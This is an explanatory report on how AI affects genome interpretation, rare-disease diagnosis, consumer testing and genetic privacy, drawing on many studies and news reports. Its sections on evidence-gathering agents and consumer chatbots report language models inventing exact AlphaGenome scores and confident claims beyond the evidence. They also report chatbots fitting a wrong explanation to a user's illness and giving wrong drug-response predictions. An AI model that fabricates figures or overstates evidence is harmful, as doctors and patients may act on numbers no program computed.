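Malvika Tejura and colleagues at the Brotman Baty Institute and the University of Washington found that this pooling hides large differences between genes, so a threshold that works well on average can give misleading results in particular genes. Tejura says in the Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration* that model output "must be tested against control variants and adjusted as needed". The team built a website that shows how predictors' scores are distributed in 3,668 disease-relevant genes, so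 laboratories can see where the standard thresholds look unsafe.

Such differences affect many patients, because about 86% of the missense variants in ClinVar are of uncertain significance. Predictors can score nearly all of them, so a laboratory that relied on poorly calibrated scores could quickly reclassify many variants wrongly.

Calibrating each gene separately would help, but there is often too little data to do it well. The ACVRL1 study had Evo 2 scores for 309 classified variants, but only 13 were on the benign side. Evo 2's estimated accuracy was 0.797, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.656 to 0.921, so the true figure could be mediocre or very good. Many disease genes have fewer classified variants than ACVRL1. For such a gene, a cautious laboratory could count a high score only as supporting evidence, even where the genome-wide thresholds would allow moderate or strong.

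### Ancestry

Predictors can also perform differently for people of different ancestries. Genomics England, the government-owned company behind Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, led a study of more than 29,000 participants with rare conditions to see whether ancestry affects which variants are investigated first. It concluded that more diverse datasets could make diagnoses fairer and more accurate for everyone (Genomics England, *More diverse genomic datasets could improve equity in rare conditions*, August 2026).

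A harmless variant can look rare when databases include few people from the population that carries it, and this can bias its interpretation. The same error could also enter a model during training. The AVI score, for example, was trained to treat variants with a frequency below 0.1% as more likely to be harmful, so a harmless variant from a poorly sampled population could end up among the harmful training examples.

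Models that learn from other species, such as GPN-Star, avoid this problem in training. They are still exposed to it because laboratories would calibrate their scores against ClinVar, where many classifications rely on the same population databases. Some tests of these models also exclude most of the world's populations. For example, Ye and colleagues used data from 161,822 people of European ancestry to measure how many more genes GPN-Star could link to traits.

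### Matching variants to symptoms

A predictor scores variants without using the patient's symptoms, so it may give a high score to a variant that damages a gene unrelated to the illness. Ranking programs address this by comparing the genes on the patient's list with the symptoms, which the doctor enters as standard terms from a catalogue called the Human Phenotype Ontology.

*Clinical Evaluation of an AI System for Streamlined Variant Interpretation* (Ruzicka, Ravel et al., 2025) tested one such program, DiagAI. It predicts each variant's ACMG class from 72 features, including predictor scores, population frequency and earlier ClinVar submissions. It then adds the symptoms, the pattern of inheritance and the parents' variants if they are available, and returns a ranked shortlist. The team ran it on stored protein-coding DNA sequences from 966 adults with unexplained kidney disease. Geneticists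 had found the cause in 196 of them.

| Result in the 196 diagnosed patients | With symptoms | Without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist contained the causal variant | 95% | about 90% |
| Causal variant ranked first | 74% | 42% |
| Median length of shortlist | 12 | 9 |

Symptoms made the most difference at the top of the list. For a specialist, a shortlist of 12 variants that nearly always contains the answer would save a great deal of reading. But DiagAI was much worse at deciding which patients had an answer to find. It flagged only 112 of the 196 diagnosed patients as likely to get a diagnosis, and also flagged 57 of the 770 undiagnosed ones. A hospital that reviewed only the flagged patients would have missed 84 diagnoses. (Some of the 57 might have a diagnosis that the geneticists overlooked, which this kind of study can't reveal.)

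The ten causal variants missing from the shortlists produced with symptoms show how DiagAI depends on ClinVar. ClinVar classified five of them as benign and had uncertain or conflicting classifications for three. The geneticists recognised the variants as causal because they knew of recent research or had specialist knowledge of kidney disease. This dependence may also make the results look better than they would be for new variants, because 85 of the 176 different causal variants in the study already had ClinVar submissions, and DiagAI had trained on 2.5 million ClinVar variants. For the 91 without a submission, DiagAI relied mostly on predictor scores, so any calibration error in those scores would carry over into the ranking.

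DiagAI also ranked genes better than two other programs, Exomiser and AI-MARRVEL, when all three were given the patients' symptoms. Several of the researchers work for SeqOne, which sells DiagAI, and the team ran a reduced version of AI-MARRVEL that lacked a major catalogue of disease variants. Ruzicka and colleagues conclude that expert review is still essential.

### Language models that gather evidence

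Specialists spend much of their time reading. They have to look for papers that describe experiments on the variant in question, check that each paper concerns the same variant, and decide what the results mean. Language models can read far faster, and developers are now building agents around them. *DeepBD* (2026) presents an agent that ranks variants in genetic birth defects, and *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) presents one for clinical genome analysis. Such an agent typically takes a patient's variants and symptoms and produces a ranked list or a draft classification with its reasons.

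Researchers have mostly tested parts of this work separately. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) tested models on papers that ClinGen's experts had already assessed. Given a variant and a full paper, the models had to extract the experimental result and classify it as evidence for or against the variant being harmful. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, was right 96% of the time. Its specificity was 0.83, which means that it got about one in six of the negative cases wrong. Positive cases must have made up most of the test, which is why the overall accuracy was still high. In a clinic, such errors would tend to make variants look more harmful than they are.

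A more modest use of AI is to decide which variants a specialist should review first. ClinVar-BERT, a language model described in BWH Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026), searches the free-text summaries that laboratories attach to their ClinVar submissions to find uncertain variants whose summaries already contain evidence for or against harm. The specialist still makes the classification, so a mistake by the model mainly wastes the specialist's time or delays a review.

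*An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026) tested AI agents on the research task of finding the gene responsible for a link between a region of the genome and a trait. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the right gene first in 144 of 296 regions, or 49%. However, it received the candidate genes in an order that already reflected the evidence, and always choosing the first would have been right in 117 regions. An agent running on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, was also right in 117, so it was no more accurate than the order it was given.

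The GPT-5.2 agent's success also depended heavily on the list of candidate genes it was given. It picked the correct gene in 137 of the 182 regions where the pipeline's ordinary search had supplied the candidates, but in only seven of the other 114, where the researchers had apparently added the correct gene because the search had missed it. A stronger language model may weigh evidence better, but it can't compensate for a search that returns the wrong evidence.

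Language models also produce invented findings or claims that go beyond the evidence. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) reports that researchers prompted GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to interpret a well-studied non-coding variant. All three gave confident answers that mixed general knowledge about the region with specific claims about the variant. The answers did not distinguish a protein's presence in a tissue from a change in how it binds to the altered DNA, and none included a caveat about the limits of the model's knowledge. The researchers call this an informal observation. It covered one variant and models that are no longer the newest, so it illustrates a type of error but does not establish how common it is.

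*PEN-STACK* (2026) asked language models for values they could not obtain. One question requested the exact AlphaGenome splicing score for a gene edit that would correct the most common cystic fibrosis mutation. In the printed answers, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen each returned precise-looking numbers, including unrequested safety scores. Qwen placed the target on chromosome 22, although the cystic fibrosis gene is on chromosome 7. The researchers recorded fabrication in all six attempts by each model.

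The study recorded the same for Claude, but the Claude answer it prints declines to give a score and wrongly states that AlphaGenome is not a real tool. The study's fabrication counts therefore need careful reading, because they can count an invented number and a refusal with a false explanation together. The invented number is probably more dangerous in a clinic, since a doctor can see that an answer is missing but can't tell from a decimal whether any program calculated it.

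Developers can reduce this risk by making an agent fetch every score from the program that produces it and record the score's source. Some systems, including the research workbench Claude Science, also use a second agent to check citations and numbers. Both steps could miss the error in the ARGUS example, where a real paper may concern the right region of the genome but not have tested the variant in question. The o4-mini test included an explicit check that the paper and the question concerned the same variant, and an agent used in a clinic would need one too.

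## What do patients gain?

Some patients get a diagnosis within days instead of months, and others get one after years without an answer. The strongest evidence comes from studies of rapid sequencing in critically ill infants, but those studies did not test AI. The evidence for AI and other automated tools comes mainly from reanalysis of unsolved cases, where the tools have helped find a cause for roughly one patient in twenty. Neither set of studies has yet shown that patients live longer.

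### Rapid sequencing in intensive care

About 15% of critically ill infants born in the United States have a genetic disorder, according to *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children* (Kansal, 2025). Some of these disorders progress so fast that a diagnosis can guide treatment only if it comes early. Occasionally, an early diagnosis transforms treatment. Kansal cites a 2011 case of a 15-month-old with a severe bowel disease that had not responded to treatment. Sequencing revealed an unsuspected genetic cause, and a stem cell transplant cleared up the bowel disease completely.

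Randomised trials give a better idea of what happens to a typical patient. Petrikin, Cakici and colleagues (2018), in *The NSIGHT1-randomized controlled trial*, assigned 65 infants under four months old to standard genetic tests, either alone or with rapid sequencing of the child and both parents. Within 28 days, 10 of the 32 infants in the rapid-sequencing group had a diagnosis, compared with 1 of the 33 in the standard-test group. Among infants who received a diagnosis, the median wait was 13 days in the rapid-sequencing group and 107 days in the standard-test group.

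The trial is less clear on whether rapid sequencing leads to more diagnoses in the end. Ordinary genomic tests became widely available during the trial, and 24 of the 33 control infants had one. Doctors also asked to move some control infants into the rapid group, and the team stopped the trial early. By then 41% of the rapid group and 24% of the controls had a diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. Four infants in each group died within 180 days, and the average age at discharge was almost the same in both groups.

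*Whole genome sequencing changes clinical management*, from 2 Minute Medicine, describes a larger trial that assigned 354 infants in five American intensive care units to sequencing either 15 or 60 days after they enrolled. Sequencing led to diagnoses and changes in care, but it did not significantly affect survival or length of stay. A trial of this size could easily miss a survival benefit if only a few infants in a hundred have a disease that early treatment can cure.

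A third trial, NSIGHT2, compared rapid sequencing of the whole genome with rapid sequencing of the protein-coding part alone. Only about 20% of its infants received a diagnosis, according to the review *Rapid genomic sequencing for genetic disease diagnosis and therapy*. Nearly half of all admissions to the unit were eligible for the trial, while most studies select infants who already look likely to have a genetic disease. Who gets selected explains much of the variation in diagnosis rates between studies. Another review, *Diagnostic genomic sequencing in critically ill children*, found that 36% of 2,874 children across 31 studies received a diagnosis, with rates in individual studies ranging from 19% to 83%. Most of those studies had no comparison group.

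Four larger cohorts show what hospitals can achieve outside a randomised trial. In *Project Baby Bear*, Dimmock, Caylor and colleagues (2021) offered rapid sequencing to infants on public insurance at five Californian hospitals. *Multi-center implementation of rapid whole genome sequencing* covers eight hospitals, and Australian Genomics' *Rapid genomic sequencing transforming critical care for children* describes a programme at 17. *Rapid Genome Sequencing Compared to a Gene Panel in Critically Ill Infants* (Lavelle, Maron and colleagues, 2025) uses data from GEMINI, an American study in which every infant had both genome sequencing and a cheaper test of 1,722 genes.

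| Study | Patients | Share diagnosed by genome sequencing | Typical time to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Baby Bear | 184 | 40% | 3 days |
| Eight-hospital study | 188 | 35% | 6 days |
| Australian Genomics | 290 families | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GEMINI | 400 | 49% | 6.1 days |

The gene panel in GEMINI found a diagnosis for 27% of the infants. Both GEMINI figures are somewhat high because the study counted a variant of uncertain significance as a diagnosis if the gene fitted the infant's symptoms.

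### Changes in treatment and cost

A diagnosis directly helps the infant only if doctors then change the infant's care. In 29 studies covered by *Diagnostic genomic sequencing in critically ill children*, an average of 27% of the children tested had a change in treatment, such as a new drug or a cancelled operation, with a range of 7% to 63%. *Provider Perceptions of the Impact of Rapid Whole Genome Sequencing* suggests that such figures vary partly because researchers define a change in care differently.

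In NSIGHT1, 20 of the 21 infants with a diagnosis had some change in management, but the number drops to 10 if the definition excludes genetic and reproductive counselling for the parents. Counselling helps a couple decide whether to have another child, but it does not treat the infant in intensive care.

In Project Baby Bear, care changed for 58 of the 184 infants. Doctors cancelled a planned operation for 16 infants, started a new drug for 16 and changed the diet of nine. Negative results sometimes affected decisions too. One infant had seizures that no drug controlled, and sequencing showed that a genetic epilepsy with a specific treatment was very unlikely to be the cause. The parents then chose comfort care.

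In the eight-hospital study, doctors reported a major change in care for 23% of infants whose result was a variant of uncertain significance. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, for instance if doctors ordered further tests. But the ACMG guideline reserves treatment decisions for the two pathogenic classes, so some doctors may have drawn stronger conclusions from the results than the evidence supported.

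Dimmock and colleagues estimate that Project Baby Bear cost $1.7 million and saved $2.2 million to $2.9 million, mostly through shorter hospital stays. The project had no control group, so doctors estimated what would have happened to each infant without sequencing. When they disagreed, the team used the lower estimate of savings. Shorter stays do not always mean healthier infants, because some families chose comfort care after a diagnosis.

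GEMINI's estimate is much larger. Lavelle and colleagues calculate that sequencing the genome in the first week saves $158,592 per infant over a year, compared with starting with the gene panel and sequencing the genome later if the panel finds nothing. However, the savings in their data were associated with early testing of either kind, whether or not it produced a diagnosis. Infants tested after the first week must still have been in hospital then, so that group probably contained more infants who would have had long stays anyway. The researchers adjusted for birth weight, income and other differences, but such adjustments rarely remove this kind of bias completely. They also found no significant effect on quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines survival with quality of life.

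None of these trials and cohorts was designed to test AI. In Project Baby Bear, clinical geneticists interpreted the variants under the standard guideline. NSIGHT1 enrolled its last infant in June 2016, before Google released DeepVariant. Some of the laboratories may have used software with machine-learned parts, but the studies compared different tests or timings, or had no comparison group. Their results therefore support rapid sequencing, and AI contributes to that benefit only if it makes the testing faster, cheaper or more accurate.

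### A language model and 376 unsolved cases

Finding diagnoses that specialists have missed is a clearer test of AI. In June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI published such a test in the journal NEJM AI. They used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI reasoning model that can search the literature, to reanalyse 376 unsolved cases. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method and results.

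For each case, the team gave the model a de-identified file with the patient's symptoms in standard terms, a filtered table of variants and sometimes a doctor's notes. The table showed how rare each variant was, what it probably did to the protein, how ClinVar classified it and how clearly the sequencer had read it in each family member. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it.

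At least two team members then checked each candidate using the ACMG guideline. The team counted a diagnosis only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the family had received the result.

| Group | Yield | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 13.3% | 2 of 15 cases |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10.0% | 10 of 100 cases |
| Neuromuscular disease | 6.6% | 4 of 61 cases |
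| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 1.0% | 2 of 200 cases |
| All groups | 4.8% | 18 of 376 cases |

The 18 diagnoses in 376 cases give a yield of 4.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9% to 7.5%. The interval for the psychosis group is much wider, from about 2% to 40%, because the group was so small. The low yield for sudden deaths is expected, since many of those children probably did not die of a single-gene disease.

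Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries. Someone outside the research team had already made them, but they were missing from the records the team used. Because other specialists had reached the same diagnoses independently, these seven are good evidence that the model can find a correct answer, but weaker evidence that it benefits patients. Without them, the study produced a new diagnosis in 11 cases, or 2.9%.

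Several of the 18 causal variants were already listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in public databases, so those cases mainly required someone to look again. Other cases required more inference. In one child with early psychosis, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The input data listed no such deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it.

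The team had first tried the method on cases with known answers. The model named the correct gene and variant in both runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, and it gave the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 patients with neuromuscular disease. The researchers used these cases to improve their instructions to the model, so the scores may overstate its accuracy.

The study was retrospective and had no comparison group of similar cases given ordinary expert review, so it is unclear how many of the 18 diagnoses specialists would have found by looking again. They could easily have found a good number. A meta-analysis of 29 studies, cited in *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, found that reanalysis after about two years solved 10% of unsolved cases. Many of the cases in the OpenAI study had already been reviewed several times, so any method would probably solve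 a smaller share of them.

The reviewers could also see the model's confidence in each answer, which may have influenced them. The team did not measure the time saved, the cost, the number of wrong suggestions experts had to check or changes in patients' care. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and its foundation is funding the next stage of the hospital's work. According to Dataconomy, the hospital had said in May that its AI projects had led to more than 40 diagnoses, which may include some of these 18.

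### Monthly reanalysis with Talos

Reanalysis does not require a language model. *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients* describes an earlier study of 48 children in which software took symptoms from health records and ranked the variants. This cut the median number of variants to review per case from 121 to 11.

Talos, an open-source tool that Australian and American researchers described in a journal article in June 2026, shortens the list much further. It applies fixed, configurable rules, according to the Centre for Population Genomics' *Talos*. Each run checks a patient's stored variants against the latest versions of ClinVar and PanelApp Australia, a database that links genes to diseases. It keeps only variants that fit the way the disease is inherited and are likely to meet the criteria for a clinical report. Later runs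 show a variant only if the evidence about it has changed.

Microsoft's *Talos*, written by two of the tool's developers, reports a test on 1,089 patients whose cases experts had already analysed by hand. In the cohort of critically ill children, whose parents had also been sequenced, Talos found 90% of the diagnoses within its scope and returned a median of 1.3 variants per family. The ranking program Exomiser found about as many diagnoses if specialists read its whole list, but significantly fewer if they read only the top five.

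The developers then ran Talos on 4,735 people whom earlier tests had not diagnosed. This led to 241 diagnoses in 238 people, a yield of 5.1%, and accredited laboratories confirmed every variant. New links between genes and diseases accounted for 32% of the diagnoses, and new evidence about particular variants for 22%. The largest share, 45%, came from better filtering and analysis. In some of those cases, the original laboratory had not looked for missing or duplicated stretches of DNA, or had searched too narrow a set of genes.

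This yield is close to that of the OpenAI study, but the two methods may not be equally good, because the Boston patients had generally been through more expert review, which should have left fewer easy cases. A fair comparison would run both on the same patients. Talos would probably have caught at least some of the variants that public databases already listed as pathogenic, but it probably would not have inferred the missing piece of chromosome 22 from poor-quality readings. Its initial annotation costs about $11 in computing per 1,000 genomes. A hospital could therefore run Talos on everyone and keep the language model for patients whose cases remain unsolved.

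Victorian Clinical Genetics Services, an Australian laboratory, already uses Talos routinely. Every month it reanalyses eligible undiagnosed patients' data going back to 2019, at no charge, according to its *Automated reanalysis using Talos*. If a patient develops new symptoms, the doctor has to request a manual reanalysis, which costs extra.

A specialist must still classify each variant that Talos returns. The Centre for Population Genomics, which helped develop Talos, is building a system based on Anthropic's Claude to draft these classifications for experts to review, according to Anthropic (2026). The announcement includes no results. Such a system could save experts a lot of reading, but a convincing draft may make them less likely to spot a mistake, such as giving one piece of evidence too much weight. A useful trial would therefore measure how often experts catch errors in the drafts,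 as well as how much time the drafts save.

### What limits the gain

More than half of patients with a suspected rare disease remain undiagnosed after their first genomic test, according to Zornitza Stark, a clinical geneticist quoted in AZoLifeSciences' *Open-Source Genomic Tool Accelerates Diagnoses for Rare Diseases* (2026). Even if reanalysis solves 5% of those cases, most will remain unsolved. Illumina's *In Canada, researching the use of AI to accelerate answers* (2026) attributes unsolved cases largely to links between genes and diseases that are still unknown or extremely rare. Better ranking of variants can't fully solve that problem, because an unsolved case may involve a gene that researchers haven't yet linked to any disease. In the Canadian study that Illumina describes, AI software put the causal variant in its top tier in 98.8% of 852 children's cases, but geneticists already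 knew the cause in all of them.

Many patients who get a diagnosis have no treatment available. Kyra, one of the patients in the OpenAI study, first showed muscle weakness at nine and depended on a ventilator and a wheelchair by 13. She learned the cause, a very rare muscle disease, shortly before her 28th birthday. OpenAI reports that the diagnosis brought some closure but does not describe any treatment. Anthropic says that developing a new therapy after a confirmed genetic diagnosis takes one to two years, much of it spent waiting for manufacturing slots and running safety studies.

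Limited access also reduces what patients gain, especially in the United States. Lavelle and colleagues write that most state Medicaid programmes, which cover about 40% of American children, do not routinely pay hospitals for rapid genome sequencing of inpatients. Most private insurers do not either. Kansal adds that genetic counsellors are in short supply.

Hospitals that offer rapid sequencing do not always use it. *Quality improvement initiative to optimize use of rapid genomic sequencing* describes one advanced neonatal unit's effort to test more eligible infants. The share tested rose from 37% to 54%. The median time from the genetics consultation to the result fell only from 32 days to 27, even though the laboratory stages took about four hours in the same-day pilot. For infants in such a unit, earlier referral and ordering would probably help more than a faster sequencer.

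Reanalysis can help only people who already have a genome on file, but it is cheap enough that a yield of 5% can be worthwhile. If a country had stored 100,000 unsolved genomes, reanalysis at the Talos rate would diagnose about 5,000 people. If the tool returned 1.3 variants per person and a specialist spent half an hour on each, the review would take 65,000 hours, or about 13 hours per diagnosis. The real figure could be higher, because most of the 4,735 people were sequenced without their parents, which usually leaves more variants to check. Confirmatory tests and counselling would add to the cost, but 13 hours of a specialist's time costs far less than the roughly $23,000 per diagnosis that Project Baby Bear spent, including sequencing.

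Most of this gain comes the first time a tool examines a group of patients, which produced 92% of the diagnoses in the Talos programme. Over 29 monthly cycles, each later run returned an average of one variant per 200 patients. For 100,000 genomes, that would be about 500 variants a month, or 250 hours of review at the same assumed 30 minutes each. Patients would not have to wait for a doctor to reopen their case. Diagnoses came an average of 32 days after new evidence was published in a database.

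## How can cheap genome reading harm the people whose genomes are read?

A wrong result can lead a healthy person to have needless surgery or reassure someone who is at risk. Insurers, governments and thieves can also use correct results against the people tested. The evidence on wrong results is strong, and most of it predates AI chatbots. Breaches have exposed genetic or health data on millions of people, but there is much less evidence that anyone has used such data against a particular person. So far, AI seems to have mostly made these harms easier to cause rather than created new ones.

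### Sequencing at home

In 2026 Seth Howes, who has a family history of autoimmune disease, reported that he had sequenced his own genome at his kitchen table. According to Tom's Hardware's *Biohacker claims to have sequenced their own genome at the kitchen table*, he used a MinION, a pocket-sized nanopore sequencer that costs $3,200, and put the cost of each run at about $1,100, including $900 for a single-use part. He used Claude to list genes relevant to his family's illness for the sequencer to concentrate on, and processed the data on a high-end Apple desktop computer.

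Howes did not disclose what he found and acknowledged that a kitchen test lacks the accuracy and rigour of a clinical diagnosis. His later run on more expensive equipment reached 30-fold coverage, about the same as a hospital laboratory. The link site Backlist notes that every step from saliva to sequence took place in a single room. The $1,100 figure applies only to the earlier run, which focused on selected genes. Neither report describes a certified laboratory confirming any of his variants. Even 30-fold coverage does not show whether a variant is medically significant.

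Other hobbyists have had mixed results. Langenkamp's *How to sequence your DNA for <$2k* describes two runs, one of which ended in a hardware error. Together they covered about 13% of the genome, and a quarter of the DNA was not human. Langenkamp called the results "basically useless for analysis". Woolf's *How to sequence your own DNA at home* reports five runs with a MinION. Woolf needed about two months to assemble everything for a complete, high-quality run, and thinks the average person still can't afford it.

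AI has made the programming much easier for these hobbyists, but they still need equipment and some laboratory skill. Few people are likely to sequence their genomes at home when a company will do it for $399. Many more will pay for sequencing and ask a chatbot what the results mean.

### A genome explained by chatbots

A person with bipolar disorder bought genome sequencing from Nucleus Genomics and published an account of analysing the data with Claude and GPT-5.4. The writer knew little about genetics and hoped to learn which biological process was causing the illness.

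The models began with about a hundred genes linked to inflammation, the body clock, mood and drug response. They found variants in every category and combined them into an explanation that seemed to fit the writer's whole life. When the writer asked for a critical review, the models rejected that explanation. Everyone has variants in some of these genes, so the same method could have produced a convincing explanation for almost anybody.

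The models then screened all five million variants and narrowed them to 27. The most exciting candidate was an apparently new and damaging change in SYN2, a gene associated with bipolar disorder and with response to lithium, a common treatment for it. The change turned out to be a sequencing error. Only 3 of the 37 readings at that position showed it, and the variant-calling software had marked it as unreliable, but the models' analysis had not checked for such warnings.

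The writer learned of another error from a reader after publication. The writer had calculated risk scores for several common conditions, which add up the small effects of many variants. Many of these scores also need the places where a person matches the reference genome, which a standard variant file leaves out. One of the models had noted this problem in a code comment but did not fix it.

In this account, the AI models that caused a false alarm with a mistaken explanation also found most of its faults, but only after a sceptical user asked them to. Someone who stopped at the first answer would have been left with a detailed but wrong explanation of their illness.

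Advice about medicines was the most useful part of the analysis, and potentially the most dangerous. Some genes affect how quickly the body breaks down particular drugs, and clinical guidelines recommend dose changes for people with certain variants of them. The writer's genome indicated that several of the enzymes that break down drugs were less active than usual, which might explain why the writer had always been sensitive to small doses. To test the models, the writer gave the genetic results to fresh sessions and asked for predictions about 18 drugs. The models were fully right about six or seven and partly right about three to five.

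Relying on some of the wrong predictions could have harmed the writer. Both models predicted that codeine, an opioid painkiller, would work poorly, but it worked normally. A patient who believed the prediction might have taken too much. Claude predicted that the sedative diazepam would wear off quickly, but it left the writer groggy for 24 to 36 hours. Neither model reported a genetic reason for caution with temazepam, another sedative, which had the same effect. The models correctly stated that the enzymes they had been asked about do not clear temazepam, but a user could easily take "no genetic concern" to mean "safe". A doctor or pharmacist would also consider the patient's other medicines, other illnesses and past reactions before changing a dose.

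### Consumer results that failed confirmation

Most consumer tests have used chips, which check hundreds of thousands of preselected positions instead of sequencing the genome. *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (Weedon, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) compared chip results with sequencing for 49,908 UK Biobank participants. For common variants, the chips were about 99% accurate or better on every measure. For variants with a frequency below 0.001%, sequencing confirmed only 16% of the chips' positive results.

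Software interprets a genotyping chip's signals by grouping many people by similar readings. If only one person in the batch carries a variant, the software can hardly distinguish that person's signal from noise. A chip also tests thousands of rare variants at once, and nearly everyone lacks nearly all of them, so even a low error rate produces more false positives than true positives.

The chips reported a disease-causing variant in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 in 889 participants, but only 37 of them (4.2%) had one. The chips also missed a variant they were supposed to detect in 70 participants. The 4.2% figure is low partly because of one chip design, which produced 695 of the 852 false positives even though UK Biobank had used it for only 4,037 participants. With the other design, 17% of the positive results were correct, still far too few to justify surgery without another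 test.

Weedon and colleagues also examined 21 people who had bought a 23andMe test and had their genomes sequenced. For 20 of them, the chip data falsely showed at least one disease-causing variant. One of these false variants was in KCNQ2, the gene responsible for one infant's epilepsy in the Boston pilot. An adult can probably dismiss a false warning about a disease of infancy, but other false variants were in genes linked to a very high risk of bowel cancer.

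Many companies check the variants they report to customers. The errors are mostly in the raw data, which customers can download and have another service analyze. *Test-takers' perspectives on consumer genetic testing for hereditary cancer risk* describes three people, out of 30 interviewed, whose 23andMe reports were negative. All three then submitted their raw data to a service called Promethease and received positive results, but clinical tests later showed that none of them had the variant.

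Genetic tests can misread a person's DNA, and they can also misinterpret the variants they find. *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 49 patients whose doctors had sent samples to the testing company Ambry Genetics to check consumer results. Ambry could not find 17 of the 43 reported variants, or 40%. Consumer companies or interpretation services had also labelled eight variants as increasing the risk of disease, but Ambry classified seven of them as benign and one as uncertain. One of the benign variants, in BRCA2, has a population frequency of about 24%, which is too common to be a major cause of a rare hereditary cancer.

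In one case, a patient with a suspected connective tissue disorder showed a doctor a report that listed five "mutations". The doctor ordered a test of 22 genes, which found nothing. The 40% figure does not apply to all customers, because these patients had results that worried someone enough to order another test. The researchers also work for Ambry, which sells confirmation tests. But publicly funded Australian genetics services estimated that they had tried to validate consumer results for 34 patients and confirmed only three, according to *Sharing behavior and health care utilization following direct-to-consumer genetic testing*.

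False alarms can lead to medical treatment as well as worry. *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* cites a report on several cases in which a consumer test made people believe that they or their child might have a potentially fatal heart condition. Some of these cases led to surgery or other medical action. False alarms also take up specialists' time. In a study of 961 customers, 11% reported having follow-up tests or examinations, though some of those were no doubt justified. Staff interviewed for *Routes to expanded carrier screening in the UK* said that people with consumer results were adding significantly to the workload of National Health Service (NHS) genetics clinics.

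False reassurance is harder to detect, because people who believe they are safe have no reason to see a doctor. Some consumer tests look for only three BRCA variants, which are most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. According to *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening*, such a test misses 10% of disease-causing BRCA variants even in Ashkenazi Jews, and more than 90% of the actionable results in people of other descent. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* (Horton, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) therefore advises doctors to refer patients who meet the usual criteria for genetic testing, whatever a consumer test found.

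Cheap sequencing reduces some of these harms. Sequencing does not depend on grouping people by their signals, so it reads rare variants far more accurately than a chip, and it covers whole genes instead of a few positions. But it also gives customers millions of variants to worry about, and an AI agent can look up every one. As customers move from chips to whole genomes, a larger share of false alarms will probably come from interpretation. To find out whether chatbots increase or reduce the total number of false alarms, researchers would have to do what Weedon and colleagues did for chips and compare customers' conclusions with those of a clinical laboratory.

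### Identifying people in anonymous data

Researchers usually share genomes and health records without names, but this does not make a genome anonymous. Apart from identical twins, no two people have the same genome, and relatives may have published information that helps to identify its owner. In 2013 a team led by the geneticist Yaniv Erlich identified nearly 50 people from genomes that a research project had published without names, using only information freely available on the internet. The team did this to demonstrate the risk and did not publish the names.

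A much larger set of health data leaked in April 2026, when sellers offered UK Biobank data in three listings on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* reports that the data covered all 500,000 volunteers. It had no names, addresses or full dates of birth, but a British minister said it could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples.

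UK Biobank (2026) reported in June that its oversight committee had traced the listings offering its data for sale on Alibaba to approved projects at Chinese hospitals, not to a hack. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had gained access in a similar way. UK Biobank's rules forbade researchers to export data on individual participants, but no one checked the files they downloaded. Its monitoring also missed the listings, and it learned of them from an anonymous email. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes that no one bought the data, although its independent adviser warned that some of the facts were hard to verify.

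The committee's report assures participants that the data contain no "indirectly identifiable information". But Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) reports that UK Biobank has separately warned that participants who post details of their family tree could be identified if someone compares those details with its data. The assurance therefore seems too strong, at least for people who have shared information about themselves elsewhere.

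No one knows how many of the 500,000 people could be identified. The committee found that the research on re-identification lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and recommended a study that takes the next generation of AI models into account. AI probably affects how much work re-identification takes more than whether it is possible. Erlich's team needed expertise and patience to match genomes with public records, and AI agents can now do much of this searching. This matters most for old datasets, which researchers judged safe to share when identifying each person would have taken days of skilled work.

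Protecting the data can also disrupt research. UK Biobank closed its research platform to all users on 23 April and said that it would stay closed until every download could be checked. Researchers reported that the closure interrupted analyses and put thesis deadlines at risk. By 22 May, only 158 participants had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw. In July, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which advises organisations on how to give approved users access to genomic data.

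### What relatives reveal

A genetic test also reveals information about relatives who never took it. Parents and children share half of their DNA, as do siblings on average. If a test shows that a woman inherited a harmful BRCA1 variant, it also shows that each of her siblings has about a 50% chance of carrying it, including siblings who would rather not know.

The 2023 breach at 23andMe shows how far such connections reach. The attackers logged in with passwords that customers had also used on other websites. TIME reported that they directly accessed about 14,000 accounts, or 0.1% of the company's 14 million customers, but regulators later put the number at more than 18,000, according to the email security company Paubox. Because many customers had agreed to share information with their genetic relatives, including distant cousins they had never met, the attackers could reach data on almost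 seven million people, or nearly 400 for every account they entered. The exposed information included health details and race or ethnicity.

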